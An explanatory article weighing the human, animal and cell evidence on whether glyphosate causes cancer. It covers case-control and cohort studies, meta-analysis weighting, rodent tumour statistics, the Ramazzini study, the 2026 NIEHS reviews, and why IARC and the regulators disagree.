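If patients remember past spraying better than healthy people do, this recall bias makes glyphosate look more dangerous than it is. Sources disagree about how much recall bias affects the glyphosate studies. *Glyphosate and Glyphosate-Based Herbicides Cancer Hazard Assessment Protocol* (Quraishi, Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods for a US government review of the human studies. It cites a 1990 review of herbicide research that found little sign of a substantial difference in recall between cases and controls.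 The blogger Cremieux argues the opposite in *The NIH Glyphosate Report*. By his count, 82% of case-control estimates for pesticides other than glyphosate are above 1, compared with 53% in cohort studies. Recall bias could explain a gap that size, but so could confounding or the selective publication of positive results, and his count has not been peer-reviewed.

Confounding by other pesticides is easier to see in the data. The 2008 Swedish study compared glyphosate users with people who had used no pesticides. Pahwa and colleagues (2019) combined the American and Canadian studies in the North American Pooled Project, with 1,690 cases and 5,131 controls. The odds ratio for any glyphosate use was 1.43, but it fell to 1.13 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.51) after they adjusted for three other common pesticides. Men who handled glyphosate on more than two days a year still had an odds ratio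 of 1.73 (1.02 to 2.94). Adjustment therefore removed most of the overall association in the pooled data, but the association with more frequent use remained.

### The Agricultural Health Study

In a cohort study, researchers record the exposures of healthy people and then track who falls ill. Because participants report their exposures before any diagnosis, the disease cannot bias what they remember. The largest cohort with detailed information on glyphosate is the Agricultural Health Study, which recruited licensed pesticide applicators, most of them farmers, in Iowa and North Carolina between 1993 and 1997.

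Andreotti and colleagues (2018), in *Glyphosate Use and Cancer Incidence in the Agricultural Health Study*, followed 54,251 pesticide applicators until 2012 or 2013. About 83% had used glyphosate, and 575 of all those followed developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The researchers estimated each person's lifetime use from days of spraying and working habits that affect exposure, then divided the users into four equal groups. Compared with people who had never used glyphosate, the heaviest users had a relative risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.20). The relative risks for the three lighter groups were between 0.83 and 0.88, so there was no sign of risk rising with use.

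The heaviest users did have a higher relative risk of acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, at 2.44, but the interval (0.94 to 6.32) included 1. When the researchers ignored the most recent 20 years of spraying, the heaviest third of users had a relative risk of 2.04 (1.05 to 3.97). Nobody had predicted this link, and the study tested many cancers, so a few such results should turn up by chance. Cremieux points out that the comparison group of never-users contained only nine cases, and he recalculates the relative risk as 1.82, with an interval that includes 1. The finding deserves a second study, but it had no part in IARC's classification.

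Critics of the cohort focus on exposure misclassification, or putting people in the wrong exposure group. Glyphosate use grew enormously after recruitment began, and more than a third of the participants did not answer the follow-up interview, so the researchers used statistical estimates of their later use. Urine tests could not have solved this problem, because half of any glyphosate in urine is gone within about ten hours. They also miss many people who spray. IARC describes a study in which only 60% of farmers' samples contained detectable glyphosate on the day they applied it.

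If such errors are equally common among people who do and do not get cancer, they usually pull the relative risk towards 1. Suppose half of a cohort sprays, spraying multiplies the risk by 1.4, and 20% of each group are misclassified. The supposed sprayers then have 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.32 times the risk of true non-sprayers, and the supposed non-sprayers have 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.08 times. The study would find a relative risk of 1.32 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.22, which is an excess risk of 22% instead of the true 40%.

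This is a fair criticism, and the cohort could have missed a modest increase. But errors of this kind shrink an increase without turning it into a decrease, so they don't explain a result of 0.87. Andreotti and colleagues also found similar results when they repeated the analysis using only people who had answered both interviews.

### Three farm cohorts together

*Pesticide use and risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoid malignancies* (Leon and colleagues, 2019) combined the Agricultural Health Study with one French and one Norwegian cohort. The three cohorts included 316,270 farmers and farm workers, of whom 2,430 developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The relative risk for any use of glyphosate was 0.95 (0.77 to 1.18).

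The exception was diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, the most common fast-growing type, at 1.36 (1.00 to 1.85). This might be a real effect that disappears when all types of lymphoma are combined. In the North American pooled study, heavier users also had more than double the odds of this type. But Leon and colleagues examined 33 individual pesticides and several types of lymphoma, and with that many comparisons a borderline result is weak evidence. Il Fatto Alimentare's *Glifosato e tumori*, an Italian account of the later US review, reports that the Norwegian cohort accounted for most of the increase. Andreotti and colleagues found no association with any type in the American cohort.

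The European cohorts also had trouble measuring exposure. Researchers mostly inferred which pesticides people had used from the crops they grew and the years they grew them, so a farmer who had never used glyphosate could count as exposed.

### How a meta-analysis found a 41% increase

In 2019, Zhang, Rana and colleagues published *Exposure to glyphosate-based herbicides and risk for non-Hodgkin lymphoma*, a meta-analysis of the Agricultural Health Study and five case-control studies. It combined their results into one estimate, a relative risk of 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75). The researchers used the most heavily exposed group from each study that had one, because they reasoned that a real effect should be clearest in these people and that including farmers who sprayed once or twice would dilute it.

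The usual formula weights each study by its precision:

$$\ln RR_{\text{combined}} = \frac{\sum w_i \ln RR_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Here $RR_i$ is the result of study $i$ and $SE_i$ is the standard error of $\log RR_i$, so a study with a narrow confidence interval gets more weight. The inputs were as follows.

| Study | Exposure that counted as "high" | Relative risk | Weight |
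|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural Health Study | Top quarter, ignoring the last 20 years | 1.12 | 54% |
| Canada, 2001 | Over two days a year | 2.12 | 15% |
| United States, 2003 | Any use | 2.10 | 12% |
| France, 2009 | Any use | 1.00 | 9% |
| Sweden, 2008 | Over ten days in total | 2.36 | 7% |
| Sweden, 2002 | Any use | 1.85 | 3% |

The cohort has more than half of the weight in the combined figure of 1.41 but accounts for almost none of the increase. The five case-control studies average 1.84 on their own. The combined figure therefore averages two kinds of study that disagree, and a reader who thinks recall bias or confounding inflated the case-control results has little reason to accept it.

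The cohort's main result for the heaviest users was 0.87 (0.64 to 1.20). Zhang and colleagues instead used 1.12, from an analysis that ignores the most recent 20 years of exposure, because cancers take time to develop. That is a legitimate reason, but 20 years is long for a lymphoma, and Quraishi and colleagues cite a range of 2 to 10 years. Replacing 1.12 with 0.87 in the formula lowers the combined result to 1.25, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.57. The six studies then disagree by more than chance would normally produce. A version of the formula that allows for real differences between studies gives small ones more weight and produces an average of 1.5, with a wider interval of 0.98 to 2.35. Either way the average stays above 1, but most of the confidence that it differs from 1 is lost.

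Kabat and colleagues (2021) made a similar objection in a reanalysis, arguing that the answer depends on assumptions about exposure and the delay before cancer. The studies in the table also define "high" exposure differently. In three of them it means any use at all, and in the Swedish study eleven days of spraying in a lifetime was enough. Many people in the lower exposure groups of the American cohort probably sprayed more than that. Zhang and colleagues had good reason to isolate heavy users, but they could not do so consistently with the published studies.

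### What a relative risk of 1.41 would mean for one person

The Genetic Literacy Project, a website critical of the meta-analysis, quotes a 2019 newspaper headline saying that weedkillers raise the "risk of cancer by 41%". The estimate applied to only one cancer, in heavily exposed people. It was also a relative increase, which is hard to judge without knowing the starting risk.

Quraishi and colleagues give a rate of 22.4 new cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma a year per 100,000 American men. Over 80 years that adds up to about 1,800 per 100,000, or 1.8%. The calculation is crude because the disease becomes more common with age, and official estimates of lifetime risk for American men are a little over 2%. Taking 2% as a round figure:

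$$\text{risk if exposed} = 2\% \times 1.41 = 2.82\%$$

The increase is 0.82 percentage points, or about 8 more cases per 1,000 heavily exposed men. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

| Relative risk | Where it comes from | Lifetime risk | Change per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Agricultural Health Study, heaviest users | 1.74% | 2.6 fewer |
| 1.13 | Zhang and colleagues, lower limit | 2.26% | 2.6 more |
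| 1.41 | Zhang and colleagues, main estimate | 2.82% | 8.2 more |
| 1.75 | Zhang and colleagues, upper limit | 3.50% | 15 more |

These figures assume that glyphosate causes the difference and that the relative risk applies throughout life. The first row does not show that glyphosate protects anyone, since its interval also includes 4 more cases per 1,000. Even at a relative risk of 1.41, glyphosate would account for only 29% of cases among heavily exposed men (0.41 ÷ 1.41), and the rest would have occurred anyway.

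### The US government review of November 2026

In late 2025 the US health department asked the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), part of the National Institutes of Health, to assess whether glyphosate causes cancer, according to the NIEHS project page. The institute posted its review of the human studies as a preprint in November 2026, along with a review of animal studies and an overview of both. No journal had peer-reviewed any of the three.

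The review used only existing data. According to Il Fatto Alimentare, it drew on 11 main publications from eight studies and rated the evidence separately for each cancer. The rating was "some evidence" for non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole and for B-cell lymphomas, including diffuse large B-cell and follicular lymphoma, and "inconclusive" for multiple myeloma, Hodgkin lymphoma and T-cell lymphomas. Under the protocol, a raised and moderately precise estimate for one measure of glyphosate use can be enough for a rating of "some evidence".

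The reviewers gave their highest quality ratings to the Agricultural Health Study and InterLymph, an international pool of case-control studies. Health Nerd (2026) notes in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* that neither found an association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. InterLymph's overall estimate was a 3% increase in risk. The reviewers found that a large study from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had lowered this figure. Leaving it out raised the increase to 41%, though the interval still included no effect. The match with Zhang and colleagues' 41% is a coincidence. InterLymph's estimate therefore depends heavily on the Mayo patients, but that is not a reason to prefer the higher number unless something was wrong with the Mayo study.

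The review concluded that there was a "positive association" between glyphosate herbicides and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. But it said that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out" because the types of lymphoma involved differed from study to study. Hindustan Times' *Bayer Clears Major Roundup Hurdle, but a New Study Raises Cancer Link*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, reported that the researchers could not rule out a link, which is a different claim.

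Some readers thought the review vindicated IARC. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) said that the findings mirrored the 2015 classification. The campaign group has a reasonable case on the human evidence, because an association that chance might explain is close to IARC's definition of "limited". *NIH Researchers Link Glyphosate to Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, Leukemia*, from the campaigning outlet The Defender, emphasises that every study had at least one positive association and that the reviewers thought bias an unlikely explanation. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because studies that report many estimates will nearly always have one above 1, even for a harmless substance, and Cremieux counts 117 estimates in the review.

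Health Nerd reads the same results as "very solidly null", because the two best studies found no association and the weaker ones were inconsistent. Cremieux agrees and adds that the three studies of farmers that adjusted for other chemicals averaged 1.04, while the two that did not averaged 1.90. He also alleges many factual errors, including a statement in the overview that IARC had found "sufficient" evidence in humans. If the overview says this, it misstates the grade in dispute.

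The review's protocol originally called for a formal conclusion on the level of evidence, but NIEHS dropped that step from the papers when it decided to write them for journals. The overview concludes that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but notes that the effects were generally small and that studies did not always reproduce them, as Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* reports.

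Grading the human evidence "limited" was defensible in 2015, when several case-control studies had found an association and the only cohort had few cases. That grade is harder to defend for non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole now that larger cohort analyses have found no association and adjustment for other pesticides has removed much of the North American one. The best remaining support comes from heavier users and diffuse large B-cell lymphoma. A new panel could reasonably keep "limited" or choose "inadequate", which under IARC's rules could move glyphosate down to Group 2B. The evidence is far from "sufficient". It also doesn't show that glyphosate is harmless to the people who use it most, partly because, as Quraishi and colleagues found, nobody has published a study of cancer among the workers who manufacture it.

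## What the studies of animals and cells show

IARC graded the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in laboratory animals "sufficient", mainly because of a few tumours in male mice. The evidence in humans was only "limited", so the Group 2A classification depended heavily on the animal evidence.

### How a rodent cancer study works

In a standard study, researchers divide young rats or mice into a control group and three groups that get a low, medium or high dose of a chemical, usually in their food. Each group has about 50 males and 50 females. After roughly two years, most of a rodent's natural life, the researchers kill the survivors. Pathologists then examine slices of dozens of tissues under a microscope and count how many animals in each group have each type of tumour.

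A group of 50 animals is too small to detect a rare effect reliably. If a dose gave 1% of mice a tumour that they would never otherwise get, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 mice had one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Researchers compensate with doses far above anything people encounter, because a larger effect is easier to see.

### The tumours in male mice

IARC relied on two feeding studies in CD-1 mice, a common laboratory strain. In the first, the most heavily dosed mice ate food that was 3% glyphosate by weight for two years. In the second, the most heavily dosed mice took in 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day.

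Pathologists disagreed about the kidney tumours in the first study. The initial report listed benign tumours (adenomas) in one mouse at the middle dose and three at the high dose. EPA asked for extra slices of every male's kidneys and then for a panel of pathologists to review them. The panel reclassified three of the four tumours as cancers (carcinomas) and counted one adenoma in a control mouse. The second study had four cases of haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, all at the high dose.

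The table gives the counts from IARC and the p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if glyphosate had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. The last two columns come from exact one-sided tests on the same counts.

| Tumour in male mice | Control | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose | Trend, IARC | Trend, exact | High dose against control |
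|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney carcinoma | 0/49 | 0/49 | 1/50 | 2/50 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Kidney adenoma or carcinoma | 1/49 | 0/49 | 1/50 | 3/50 | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.32 |
| Haemangiosarcoma | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 4/50 | Below 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.059 |

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

A pairwise test compares one dosed group with the controls, while a trend test uses all the groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. The haemangiosarcomas show why the two tests can give different results.

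If glyphosate has no effect and the four tumours occur at random, each has about a one in two chance of being in the high-dose group when that group is compared only with the controls. All four would then be in the high-dose group about once in 16 times (1/2⁴). The exact figure is 5.9%, just above the usual 5% threshold. Including the two middle groups, whose 100 mice had no tumours, lowers each tumour's chance of being in the high-dose group to one in four. All four would then be there about once in 256 times (1/4⁴), and the exact figure is 0.36%.

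IARC used the Cochran–Armitage trend test:

$$z = \frac{\sum d_i\,(x_i - n_i\bar{p})}{\sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\left[\sum n_i d_i^2 - \frac{(\sum n_i d_i)^2}{N}\right]}}$$

Here $d_i$ is the dose in group $i$, $x_i$ is the number of mice with the tumour, $n_i$ is the number of mice in the group, $N$ is the total number of mice and $\bar{p}$ is the share of all mice with the tumour. For haemangiosarcoma, $\bar{p}$ is 4/200 = 0.02, so:

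$$z = \frac{4{,}000 - 1{,}400}{\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 \times 30{,}500{,}000}} = \frac{2{,}600}{773} \approx 3.4$$

A $z$ of 3.4 gives a p-value of about 0.0004, consistent with IARC's "below 0.001". But the formula is an approximation that works best with more tumours, and with only four it gives a p-value about nine times too small. The haemangiosarcoma result remains clearly significant under the exact test, but both kidney results lose significance, as their p-values rise to just above 0.06.

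The kidney result also depends on a single mouse. Without the adenoma in the control group, the exact p-value for the trend would be 0.02 instead of 0.065. The mouse tumours met IARC's standard for "sufficient" evidence because they appeared in two independent studies. Without the kidney tumours, only one study would remain, with an increase in one sex of one species. The females in that study showed no trend, with haemangiosarcomas in 0, 2, 0 and 1 mice across the four groups of 50.

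The rat studies added little to the evidence. Male rats in two studies had more benign pancreatic tumours at the lowest dose, but the number of tumours did not keep rising with dose. In one of these studies, benign liver tumours in males and benign thyroid tumours in females also tended to increase with dose. IARC's experts saw no sign that any of these tumours were progressing to cancer.

The industry studies that IARC left out for lack of detail might have strengthened its case in mice. There were seven, three in mice and four in rats. Two of the mouse studies reported significantly more malignant lymphoma in males. In one of them, lymphomas appeared in 0, 1, 2 and 5 of 51 males as the dose rose. A presentation by the statistician Christopher Portier gives p-values of 0.007 for the trend and 0.028 for the high dose against the controls, both statistically significant. None of the rat studies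 reported a significant increase in tumours.

### How many false positives to expect

A study that tests dozens of tumour types in two sexes will produce some significant results by luck. With a threshold of 0.05, researchers should expect about one false positive in every 20 tests, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. In *Accounting for Multiple Comparisons in Statistical Analysis of the Extensive Bioassay Data on Glyphosate*, Crump, Crouch and Zelterman (2020) applied this reasoning to ten rodent studies. They found no strong evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals and thought they differed from IARC mainly because IARC had not allowed for the number of tests.

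The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. The haemangiosarcoma result, with a p-value of 0.0036, would remain significant if researchers had tested no more than 14 combinations of tumour and sex, but most studies test more. However, the "one in 20" rule exaggerates the problem for rare tumours. If only two of 200 mice develop a tumour, the exact trend test cannot give a p-value below 0.06, even if both mice were in the high-dose group, so that test cannot produce a false positive. Crump and colleagues are right that IARC should have considered how many tests lay behind its significant results, but the number of tests alone doesn't show how many false positives to expect.

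In *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, Portier (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. He looked for tumours that recurred across the 13 studies he judged good enough. According to the campaign website GMWatch, he concluded that the results "clearly support" IARC's grade. Recurrence is a better guide than any single p-value, because false positives that arise by chance should appear in different tumours from study to study.

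Portier had earlier criticised the European agencies in an open letter, and GMWatch credits him with finding eight significant tumour increases that they had missed. EFSA (2017) noted in reply that his letter listed only the significant results and that his tests did not adjust for differences in survival. The first objection is serious because eight significant results could be many or few, depending on the number of tests. Survival matters because animals that live longer have more time to develop tumours, but it probably does not explain the results in IARC's two mouse studies, where survival was similar in all groups.

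### Control animals from earlier studies

Researchers can also compare tumour counts with those in control animals from past studies, known as historical controls. IARC's experts cited a database in which only one of 725 male CD-1 mice had a kidney tumour. At that rate, a group of 50 would have three or more by chance about one time in 20,000. The kidney result looks much stronger by this comparison than by the trend test, and this partly explains why the experts gave weight to so few tumours.

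But one of the study's own 49 control mice also had a kidney tumour, a rate about 15 times the historical one. Mice also differ between laboratories and over time, so the study's own controls are the better comparison. Historical data are most useful for judging whether those controls were unusual.

### Tumours at very high doses

The haemangiosarcomas appeared in mice given 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day, 2,000 times the EU's acceptable daily intake. In a study of 48 American farmers on the day they sprayed, the highest estimated absorbed dose was 0.004 milligrams per kilogram. Rats absorb about a third of the glyphosate they swallow. If mice do the same, the mice with tumours absorbed about 80,000 times as much per kilogram of body weight as the farmer with the highest dose.

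Critics argue that high doses can injure tissue or overload the body in ways that never happen at lower doses, so any tumours are weak evidence of risk to people. IARC replies that rare tumours may appear only at high doses and that the cancers occurred without toxicity. Its monograph supports the claim about toxicity for the haemangiosarcomas, since the mice in that study had normal weight and survival. The claim is less well supported for the kidney tumours, because mice at the highest dose in that study weighed less than the controls.

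Using high doses doesn't in itself weaken a hazard finding, but it matters a great deal for estimating risk, because nobody can tell from tumours at 1,000 milligrams what would happen at a fraction of one milligram.

### DNA damage and the other ingredients

IARC also rated the evidence of DNA damage "strong". In laboratory tests, pure glyphosate broke DNA strands in several kinds of human cell. Cells can repair many such breaks, so toxicologists usually give more weight to lasting chromosome damage. Tests for that damage gave conflicting results. In one study, glyphosate did not damage the chromosomes of human white blood cells, although its main breakdown product did. In mice, a single injection of glyphosate did not produce micronuclei (stray fragments of chromosome) in the bone marrow, but two daily injections did.

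The most direct evidence from people came from Colombia, where researchers took blood before and after aircraft sprayed glyphosate formulations. Micronuclei became more common in all three sprayed regions, but the size of the increase did not match the amount sprayed.

Formulations sometimes had effects that pure glyphosate did not. In one mouse experiment, a product containing 30% glyphosate left chemical attachments on DNA in the liver and kidney, while glyphosate alone left none. IARC says the other ingredients don't explain its finding, because it also rated the evidence "strong" for pure glyphosate. This reasonably answers whether glyphosate itself can damage DNA, but not how much of the damage from a formulation comes from the surfactant.

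The evidence on oxidative stress is similarly mixed, so rating it "strong" seems generous. Pure glyphosate increased a marker of oxidative DNA damage in the livers of mice but not in their kidneys, while a glyphosate formulation increased it slightly in the kidneys but not in the livers. Cremieux reports that an "exposure response" in people, from research cited by the US overview of November 2026, held for only one of three markers.

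### The Ramazzini Institute's rats

In 2015 IARC's experts had two animal cancer studies of glyphosate formulations to review, and they judged both inadequate. One had only ten rats of each sex per group. In the other, researchers painted a formulation on the skin of mice but did not examine the growths under a microscope.

The Ramazzini Institute, a cancer research centre in Bologna, Italy, published a much larger study in 2025. *Animal study on glyphosate and cancer* (2025), by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), describes its design. The researchers gave pregnant rats water containing pure glyphosate or one of two commercial formulations from the sixth day of pregnancy, then gave the offspring the same water for up to 104 weeks. The doses were 0.5, 5 and 50 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day, and the lowest equals the EU's acceptable daily intake.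 There were nine exposed groups and one control group, each with 51 males and 51 females.

The researchers reported leukaemia and tumours of the skin, thyroid, pancreas and bone, among others. *New study links common weed killer glyphosate to several cancers*, from the news site EHN, reports increases in rare tumours in all exposed groups, including those on the lowest dose. In a statement that GMWatch published, the researchers said their findings reinforced IARC's classification.

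BfR notes that exposed groups typically had only one or two animals with a given type of leukaemia or lymphoma, while the control group had none. The leukaemia counts did not clearly rise with the dose of pure glyphosate, but two blood cancers showed signs of a dose effect in rats that drank the formulations.

Cremieux counts 15 leukaemias in 918 exposed rats and none in the 102 controls. If glyphosate had no effect, each leukaemia would have a 90% chance of occurring in an exposed rat, because 90% of the rats were exposed. All 15 would occur in exposed rats about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The absence of leukaemia in the controls is therefore weak evidence that glyphosate causes it, although this calculation combines every dose and product and could miss an effect of one formulation.

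The timing of the deaths is harder to dismiss. Six of the exposed rats died of leukaemia before they were a year old, which had not happened in any of 1,670 historical controls. BfR also regarded the timing as a possible sign of a real effect. But the argument depends on the diagnoses being correct, and EFSA and ECHA asked about these, along with many other aspects of the study, when they met the Ramazzini researchers in December 2025.

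The published questions and answers in EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026) show that the researchers diagnosed leukaemia only from the appearance of the tissue, without blood smears or tests for cell markers. Their pathologists also knew which rats had been exposed. The researchers replied that US guidance supports this practice because pathologists need to compare exposed animals with controls. That is a reasonable defence of the first examination, but a second, blind reading of the disputed slides would have answered the criticism. Three control rats had also died at around 50 weeks without a clear cause, though none showed signs of leukaemia. According to Cremieux, the European regulators wrote of "reasonable doubts in the correctness of the leukaemia and lymphoma diagnoses".

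Historical controls came up again, this time as an argument against a finding of harm. BfR pointed out that leukaemia had affected up to 6% of male rats in some control groups in US government studies. No group given pure glyphosate in the Ramazzini study exceeded 1.96%, or one rat in 51. The Ramazzini researchers replied that they had not used historical controls in their statistical analysis and had mentioned them only for rare tumours.

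BfR also objected that earlier studies had used doses of about 1,000 milligrams without producing the same tumours. But those studies generally did not expose rats before birth, and BfR itself considered the designs hard to compare. If so, the new study and the earlier ones are weak evidence against each other.

EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study* reports that the European Commission had promised to amend or withdraw glyphosate's approval immediately if either agency found that it no longer met the criteria. The agencies had the raw data by 10 October 2025. On 8 September 2026, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment concluded that the study did not change its 2022 opinion that glyphosate does not warrant classification as a carcinogen. ECHA planned to publish its detailed reasoning within a few months, according to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate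 is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*.

### The US animal review of November 2026

Two months later, NIEHS reached a more worrying conclusion in the animal review that it posted beside its review of human studies. The reviewers examined six cancer studies in mice and nine in rats. According to Truthout, they concluded that the evidence "suggests" a link between glyphosate or its formulations and cancer in animals, because tumours had increased in several studies, organs and species. *NIH Researchers Link Glyphosate to Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, Leukemia*, in The Defender, highlights lymphoma and kidney tumours in mice and leukaemia in rats.

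This is not a second official grade of "sufficient". In *Glyphosate Systematic Review Protocol*, Bucher, Urich and colleagues (2026) planned to reach a formal conclusion on the strength of the animal evidence, but NIEHS dropped that step here too. The journalist Michael Balter found it telling that none of the new reviews suggested that glyphosate is safe. That is a weak argument, because reviewers who look for tumour increases across 15 studies will nearly always find some.

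Health Nerd fairly objects that the animal results are inconsistent. Health Nerd also says that the increases in the Ramazzini study came mostly at "extremely high doses", but this is misleading because the highest dose in that study was a twentieth of the 1,000 milligrams used in many earlier ones.

Cremieux's criticism is more detailed. He calculates that, across five studies combined, lymphoma affected 15% of exposed male mice and 7% of controls. But two of the studies found no increase, and another showed no pattern with dose. About half of the lymphomas at the highest doses came from a colony that EPA had excluded because of a viral infection that can cause lymphoma. GMWatch says that there is no evidence of an infection and that ECHA has admitted this. An infection would not by itself explain why exposed mice had more lymphomas than controls from the same colony, unless it spread unevenly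 between the groups.

The toxicologist David Eastmond, who served on a United Nations committee that assessed glyphosate in food in 2016, called the overall picture "messy" in *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut*. That describes the animal evidence better than "sufficient" or "none" does. Lymphoma in male mice is the most plausible effect, because it appeared in more than one study and is the same broad type of cancer as the one at issue in people. However, IARC did not base its 2015 grade on lymphoma. It relied partly on kidney tumours, which are weaker evidence than its p-values make them appear.

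## Why EPA and the European agencies concluded otherwise

The regulators read the same studies of farmers as IARC and many of the same mouse studies, but decided that glyphosate probably does not cause cancer. Most of the disagreement comes from company studies that IARC could not use and from different rules about when a few extra tumours count as evidence. A popular explanation, that IARC judged hazard while the regulators judged risk, accounts for only a small part of it.

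### What each agency concluded

EPA has changed its classification of glyphosate more than any other agency. In 1985 it classed glyphosate as a "possible human carcinogen" because of the kidney tumours in male mice that IARC relied on 30 years later. The next year, outside advisers told EPA that the tumours were too equivocal to support a classification. In 1991 EPA moved glyphosate to the other end of its scale, the group for substances with evidence that they do not cause cancer in people. Some accounts leave out the 1985 classification. *Genotoxic activity of glyphosate and co-formulants in glyphosate-based herbicides*, for example, calls the 1991 classification the initial one.

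The table also includes the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR), an expert panel that advises the UN's food agency and the World Health Organization, which is IARC's parent body.

| Date | Body | Conclusion on cancer | Hazard or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | EPA | Possible human carcinogen | Hazard |
| 1991 | EPA | Evidence of non-carcinogenicity for humans | Hazard |
| November 2015 | EFSA | Unlikely to be carcinogenic, no classification warranted | Hazard |
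| May 2016 | JMPR | Not carcinogenic in rats, possibly carcinogenic in mice at very high doses, unlikely to pose a cancer risk through food | Both |
| March 2017 | ECHA | No classification warranted | Hazard |
| December 2017 | EPA | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Hazard |
| May 2022 | ECHA | No classification warranted | Hazard |
| July 2023 | EFSA | No critical concern, using ECHA's opinion on cancer | Risk |

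The many regulatory assessments that have agreed since 1991 were not independent checks. The German institute BfR drafted the assessment behind EFSA's 2015 conclusion, and in 2023 EFSA relied on ECHA for the cancer classification. Regulators outside the United States also cite mostly the same company studies as EPA, according to *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019).

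### Did IARC judge hazard and the others risk?

ECHA is the clearest counterexample. Its committee classifies hazards without considering how much of a substance people encounter. In both opinions, it kept glyphosate's classifications for serious eye damage and toxicity to aquatic life but concluded that a cancer classification was not justified.

EU law takes its criteria from the Globally Harmonised System (GHS), a United Nations scheme for classifying chemicals. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a 2017 defence of the EU assessment by Jose Tarazona and colleagues at EFSA and BfR, states that the GHS and IARC define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence identically. The EU and IARC therefore assessed glyphosate against much the same criteria.

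IARC's categories are not consistently stricter than those of regulators, as they should be if its hazard classification were simply a more alarming exercise. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed, and reported equivalent classifications for 29, a stricter one from the EU for 14 and a stricter one from IARC for 11. (These counts add up to 54, so one of them must be slightly off.) Eight of the 11 came from recent IARC volumes, which suggests that newer evidence or newer methods explain part of the difference.

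EPA's classification, "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", is also a judgement about hazard. Under the agency's 2005 guidelines, assessors should use it when the data are robust enough to show "no basis for human hazard concern". It is the lowest of five categories. The others, in ascending order, are "inadequate information", "suggestive evidence", "likely" and "carcinogenic to humans".

The popular explanation fits some of the evidence. JMPR accepted that glyphosate might cause cancer in mice at very high doses but concluded that people would not get enough of it from food to be at risk. In September 2016 EPA similarly wrote that the evidence best supported classifying glyphosate as "not likely" to cause cancer at "doses relevant for human health risk assessment". Benbrook takes those to be the doses people get from residues in food and drink.

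Dose also enters the EU's hazard classification in a less obvious way. Very high doses can kill cells, and the growth of replacement cells can lead to tumours. EU assessors discount tumours that appear only at such toxic doses, because they want to know whether the chemical can cause cancer at lower ones. Using $r(d)$ again for the extra probability of cancer at dose $d$, the two tests are roughly:

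$$\text{IARC: } r(d) > 0 \text{ for some } d \qquad\qquad \text{EU: } r(d) > 0 \text{ for some } d \le d_{\max}$$

If a chemical causes tumours only at doses that also cause serious general toxicity in animals, IARC could classify it as a carcinogenic hazard but the EU might not, even though both are classifying hazards. But this difference can't explain the whole disagreement over glyphosate, because two of the disputed mouse studies found extra tumours at doses the animals tolerated well.

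### Company studies and published studies

Because of its rule on public evidence, IARC reviewed a different set of laboratory studies from the other agencies. In 2015 JMPR asked a task force to compare the reference lists. According to JMPR's *Pesticide residues in food 2015* (2015), the task force found 49 studies of DNA damage that IARC had cited and JMPR had not evaluated in 2004. EFSA's draft cited another 30, all unpublished and owned by companies, that neither IARC nor JMPR had evaluated. The task force recommended that JMPR consider a new evaluation, and JMPR carried one out in 2016.

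Most company studies follow Good Laboratory Practice, rules on record-keeping and procedure that regulators require so they can check the results. University laboratories often don't follow these rules. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* criticizes regulators for therefore giving little weight to academic studies that are otherwise sound.

Benbrook counted the tests for DNA damage and related effects that EPA and IARC cited, and sorted them by source. He counted a test as positive if it had a statistically significant result at at least one dose. He has been an expert witness for plaintiffs in the Roundup litigation since 2016, so he has a stake in the answer, but he published the underlying lists.

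| Substance tested | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 52 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Formulations | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 (75%) |

One possible reason for the gap is that companies and academics ran different tests. Of the 95 company tests, 51 were for mutations in bacteria, and all 51 were negative. EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient. Academics more often looked for broken DNA strands, which cells can repair, and most of those tests were positive.

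Benbrook's figures allow a fairer comparison that excludes both the bacterial tests and the tests of direct DNA damage. That leaves 27 company tests of pure glyphosate, of which one (4%) was positive, and 21 published tests, of which 12 (57%) were positive. The choice of test therefore explains some of the gap, but most of it remains.

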